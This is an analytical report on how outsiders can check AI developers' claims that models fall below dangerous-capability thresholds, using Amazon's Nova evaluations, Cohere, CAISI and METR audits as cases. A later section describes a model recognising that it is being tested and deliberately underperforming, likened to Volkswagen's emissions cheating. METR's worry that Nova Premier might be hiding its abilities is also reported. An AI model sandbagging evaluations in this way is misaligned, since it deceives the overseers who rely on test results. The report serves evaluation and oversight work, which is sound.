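This order does not match how capable the companies' models are. Nvidia's last scored release was more than a year behind the frontier, and the state laws probably require nothing of its models, yet it accepted outside audits. Amazon did not join the accord, though less than two weeks earlier it had called for rigorous testing of every model. It may have objected to the wording or to how the White House might use the accord later, so its absence does not show that it opposes audits.

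Stan also relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the accord. The accord emphasizes companies' own controls, which fits the position he and Nvidia's chief executive had taken earlier that month, that each company should assess and control its own risks. Outside auditors add a check on those controls, but a company can avoid it by not signing.

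## How to check a claim of being below the thresholds

An auditor needs a claim specific enough to be proven false. "Our models do not approach our thresholds" barely meets that standard, because it doesn't give the model, the test or the score. A company could write that sentence whether or not it had tested its models.

### What the claim has to contain

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts and settled on 28 questions, such as which version of the model the developer tested and what result would have ruled the danger out. The standard covers only the reporting, so a developer could meet it with a clear account of a poor test.

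A below-threshold claim needs at least the seven items in this table. The company, test and numbers in the example are all invented.

| Item | Illustrative claim |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Model M-4, the version we released on 1 March 2027 and tested in February |
| Measurable threshold | We treat a model as possibly dangerous in biology if it scores 30% on a named virology test with 300 questions, on which specialists average 35% |
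| Tests and scores | M-4 scored 12% |
| Elicitation | We switched safeguards off, gave the model extra training in biology and report the best of three prompting methods |
| Safety margin | 8 points, after allowing 4 for chance and 6 for better methods than ours |
| Forecast | Our models' scores have risen by about a point a month, so the margin could run out in October 2027 |
| Outsiders | A named institute repeated the test, and a named auditor read the transcripts |

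The margin is smaller than it first appears:

usable margin = limit − (score + sampling error + allowance for better elicitation) = 30 − (12 + 4 + 6) = 8 points

A company in this position has about eight months, not the 18 it would infer from the 18-point gap between its score and the limit. If its slowest safeguard takes a year to build, it is already late. The sampling error follows from the number of questions, but the six points for elicitation are a judgement, which the company could base on how much its scores rose when its own testers tried harder. The forecast is also rough, since scores rarely rise in a straight line.

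With this much detail, an outsider can prove the claim wrong by getting M-4 to score 30% or more. Few developers publish enough for outsiders to test their claims this way. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, but none fully described the elicitation or set concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* adds that the same three companies usually didn't explain why they considered a model safe despite its strong results in biology and hacking.

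Scores also mean little without a suitable comparison. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's chemistry and biology results only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, they found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the others. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison is inexact. Even so, the human scores give a very different impression from a chart of steady progress across Gemini models.

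### Amazon's report on Nova Premier

Amazon has published more evidence for its below-threshold claims than most followers. It released Nova Premier, then its most capable model, on 30 April 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nova Premier*. About ten weeks later, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, by Amazon researchers Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), compared the model with the three thresholds in Amazon's framework, which cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The researchers concluded that the model was safe for public release.

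For biology and chemistry, they began with four sets of questions: two on knowledge that could be misused, and two on whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. In January 2026, Krishna and colleagues repeated these tests on a newer model, Nova 2.0 Lite, and added a virology test. The human scores for the two laboratory-procedure tests come from METR's template.

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite | Human experts |
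|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio (knowledge) | 82% | 84% | 82% | Not given |
| WMDP-Chem (knowledge) | 63% | 66% | 71% | Not given |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory methods) | 34% | 48% | 49% | 79% |
| BioLP-Bench (laboratory methods) | 10–11% | 23% | 24% | 38% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% | 22% |

Nova Premier scored well below human experts on both laboratory tests but above them in virology. Readers of the first report could not have known this. A good score on written questions doesn't prove that a model can guide laboratory work. But Amazon defines its threshold partly by "expert-level" instruction, so it should have explained why a score above the expert average was still acceptable.

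The safety results also lack error margins, although Amazon's technical report on the same model gave 95% intervals for ordinary skills and included the prompts. The formula used for those intervals gives a range of 39% to 57% for Nova Premier's ProtocolQA score, which is based on 108 questions. Krishna and colleagues called Nova Premier's gains of two and three points over Nova Pro on the knowledge tests "modest but reliable", but the formula gives margins of about two and five points on the individual scores.

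Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, then put 120 questions about synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems to Nova Premier, and three experts rated each answer. The model refused 17% of the questions and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly. These included 44 of the questions that the experts thought it should definitely have refused, or 61% of that category. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold.

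That is much less reassuring than "safe for public release". Nobody specified what other capabilities the model would have needed, so readers cannot tell how close it came. Nemesys described its work as limited and exploratory. Its questions did not cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Krishna and colleagues do not describe any comparison with people working without the model.

Letting through 61% of the worst questions is a serious failure if Amazon is relying on refusals and filters for safety, but it does little harm if the model can't give useful help. A below-threshold claim should rest on what the model can do, but Amazon mixed evidence about the model's abilities with the effects of its safeguards, especially for hacking. In Amazon's tests, Nova Premier solved no more of the 40 hacking challenges than Nova Pro had. In one challenge, a content filter stopped the model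 before it finished its attack. In several others, Amazon thought the model had probably held back because of its safety training rather than a lack of knowledge. Amazon promises in its framework to find the outer limit of a model's abilities, and it can't do that with tests in which filters and safety training limit what the model does.

For automated AI research, METR read the full transcripts of six tasks and found that each of Nova Premier's solutions either did not work or was clearly worse than the reference solution. It agreed that the model was below the threshold and thought better prompting or modest extra training was unlikely to change that. But METR noticed that filters had also been running during a separate set of simulations, and it recommended repeating some of those simulations without safeguards to make sure the model was not hiding its abilities.

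Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the work of Nemesys and METR as "independent verification". This is a fair description of Nemesys' work, since the firm chose its own questions and had its own experts score the answers. METR reached its own judgement, but it relied on tests Amazon had run and transcripts Amazon had supplied.

### What Amazon improved, and what is still missing

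Amazon released Nova 2.0 Lite on 2 December 2025 and tested it more thoroughly, according to AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026). In a new study with nearly 800 participants, Nemesys again placed the model below the overall weapons threshold, but found that the model meaningfully improved the scientific and technical side of planning a radiological attack. A company that had skipped the study because its models were behind the frontier would have missed this finding. In response, Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring. It did not publish the size of the effect, so outsiders can't judge whether the response was adequate.

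The hacking tests became more realistic too. Amazon connected the model to practice networks on Hack The Box, a training site for security specialists, and tested it alone, with hints, and alongside a person. METR again reviewed the research tasks, this time with information about how hard Amazon had tried to bring out the model's abilities and how long Amazon might have used the model internally before release. METR wrote that this information made it more confident that Amazon's results did not severely underestimate the risk.

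| Item | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | Partly: named, but no test dates | Partly: named, but no test dates |
| Measurable threshold | No | No |
| Tests and scores | Mostly | Mostly, but no size for the radiological effect |
| Elicitation | Poor: filters interfered with some tests | Partly: METR saw more than Amazon published |
| Safety margin | No | No |
| Forecast | No | No |
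| Outsiders | Yes | Yes, with a statement in METR's own words |

Amazon's weaknesses are mostly in the parts that take the least effort. It arranged a study with hundreds of participants but never wrote down what score would be worrying. Without that limit, it could not state how far below it the models were or predict when that margin would run out. Its conclusion may well be correct for both models, but readers have to accept Amazon's interpretation of the scores.

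Cohere published far less about the dangers of Command A+, which it released in May 2026. Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) reports results for reasoning, coding, translation and spreadsheets. On a hard test of using a computer through typed commands, the model scored 25%, up from 3% for Command A Reasoning. Neither the announcement nor the model card from Cohere (2026) includes results for biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. Cohere may have run such tests privately. Its framework has no capability thresholds, so Cohere had not promised to publish results against them, and outsiders have no claim to check.

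### Four ways to check, from cheapest to most expensive

**Public benchmarks.** Outsiders can run published tests, most easily when the company offers its model's weights for download. Command A+ needs only two Nvidia H100 chips, so a university group could run Cohere's missing biology tests without asking permission. Artificial Analysis (2026) has already tested the model's general skills and confirmed its score of about 25% on the command-line test. Such checks can expose an inflated score or show that a model deserves closer attention. They are weaker evidence that a model is harmless, because many of the questions are public and narrow. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) warns that companies often draw sweeping conclusions from such tests. With a private model such as Nova Premier, outsiders usually also have to work through the filters applied to ordinary customers.

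**Comparison with a stronger model.** G42's framework and the EU's code of practice allow a company to compare its model with one already judged safe, and Nova Premier is a good candidate for this. SecureBio, which created the virology test, found that OpenAI's o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, compared with Nova Premier's 30%. OpenAI had placed both o1 and o3 below its High threshold. This somewhat supports Amazon's conclusion, provided Amazon used the same version of the test, which it did not specify.

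The follower also inherits any mistakes in the stronger model's evaluation. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* points out that o3 matched or beat human experts on most of the biology tests OpenAI reported, and that these results did not rule out dangerous abilities. Comparing scores also leaves out any difference in safeguards.

**Testing by a government institute.** Government testers can keep their questions private and do not depend on the developer for their income. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it ran the model on computers it controlled. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly, and it gave every model it compared the same computing budget. On 285 difficult hacking challenges, it estimated DeepSeek's score at 32%, against 71% for GPT-5.5.

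This is good evidence that DeepSeek's model was weaker at hacking, but CAISI did not test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. An institute also has to choose which models to test, so a small follower may wait a long time. To test a private model, the institute needs the developer's cooperation or a law that requires it. Ziosi and her co-authors want California to strengthen its system for evaluating AI, because the state's approach depends on public bodies being able to verify what companies disclose.

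**An audit with internal access** can reveal things that no outside test will show, such as whether the company uses a stronger model internally, how many prompting methods its testers tried, and whether managers saw the results before approving a release. Alaga and colleagues suggest giving auditors confidential documents and access to key staff. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went some way towards this in 2026. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes how they let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review unpublished evidence about the risk of AI agents causing harm inside the companies.

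The four companies could then approve which unpublished evidence METR made public. That condition probably made them more willing to take part, but it means readers depend on METR to object if a company removes something important. Auditors can also miss a model or a test result that nobody tells them about. An auditor who reviews only the company's own argument is especially likely to miss these, so it helps to run a few tests that the company did not choose.

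### What even good tests can miss

Weak elicitation is the most common problem, and the hardest for outsiders to detect. Amazon scored Nova Premier on a single response to each hacking challenge. A model that could solve a challenge one time in 20 would usually fail, but it would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Attackers can retry, switch prompts and add tools, so testers should report results for several attempts as well as for one.

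Tests can also become less informative over time. OpenAI used an easier version of SecureBio's virology test, with one correct answer to each question, and both o1 and o3 scored 59%. On the harder version, which requires the model to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored nine points higher than o1. Anyone who saw only OpenAI's results would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. Leaked questions, by contrast, inflate scores, which makes a false claim of being below a threshold less likely. Nemesys guarded against leaks by leaving out questions that appeared word for word in WMDP.

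A model may also recognise that it is taking a test and deliberately do badly. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning for AI. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected the test, but an AI model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Access to a model's written reasoning helps, although a model that suspects a test may not mention it there. Testers can also make tests look more like ordinary use, or train the model on similar tasks and test it again. A large jump in its score would suggest that the first score understated its abilities.

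Even an accurate result applies only to the version tested. Amazon's Nova Act, which carries out tasks in a web browser, runs on a customised version of Nova 2.0 Lite. Krishna and colleagues consider the Lite results "indicative" of that version but give no separate scores for it. Relying on the Lite results may be reasonable for a model trained to click buttons, but not for one that a customer has trained on virology papers. When a company publishes a model's weights, it can't know what others will train the model to do. The page for a single compressed version of Command A+ recorded more than 86,000 downloads in a month. A developer that publishes weights should test a copy it has trained on hazardous material and use that score in its claim.

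The claim may also leave out a company's strongest models. Amazon announced four Nova 2 models, but its safety report covers only Lite, the only general-purpose model of the four that had been fully released. The more advanced Nova 2 Pro was available in preview, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Nova (Amazon)*. Amazon promises reports on the other models as they become generally available, so some customers could use a model before its safety results are published. "Our models are below our thresholds" should cover every model the company has trained, including those that only its staff can use.

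Finally, evaluators may have reasons to please the company. A firm that hopes for another contract might describe a worrying result gently, and a nonprofit might do the same to keep its access. *Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed existing evaluation reports and found that most left out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. Amazon does not disclose in either report whether it paid Nemesys or METR. Their findings may still be right, and Nemesys did report results that were awkward for Amazon. But a company can reduce the doubt by publishing the contract terms and the evaluator's own words. Amazon paraphrased METR in its first report and quoted METR's full statement in the second.

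### Cost and secrecy

Any company that can train a large model can afford the basic tests, though small companies can fairly object that they cannot afford all the checks described here. Amazon's four question sets in biology and chemistry contain 2,589 questions. If a model used 10,000 tokens on each, the whole set would cost about $90 at DeepSeek V4 Pro's price of $3.48 per million output tokens. CAISI allowed up to a million tokens for each of its 285 hacking challenges, so those would cost up to about $1,000 at the same price. Running all of these tests ten times would cost around $11,000. Staff time to set up the tests and read the transcripts would add to this.

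Studies with people can be expensive. Amazon did not publish the cost of its study with nearly 800 participants, but if each had worked for eight hours at $50 an hour, their pay would have been about $320,000, not including the cost of recruiting them and having experts grade their work. A follower that puts off such a study should publish its scores on the question sets and name the score at which it would start one.

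The objection about secrecy is more serious. A published question about growing a pathogen could teach someone how to do it, and developers could train future models on the answers. A detailed account of elicitation might help people get dangerous answers out of the model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer leave such details out of its report and give them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, whose statement then appears in the report. In its statement on Nova 2.0 Lite, for example, METR vouches for information about elicitation that Amazon kept private.

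Companies may also want to hide how their models work from competitors, but very little of a below-threshold claim would reveal that. The model's name, the limit, the score, the margin and the date of the next test reveal nothing about its design. A score might embarrass a company whose model is weaker than its advertising suggests, but the company has already admitted the weakness by giving it as a reason for lighter duties.
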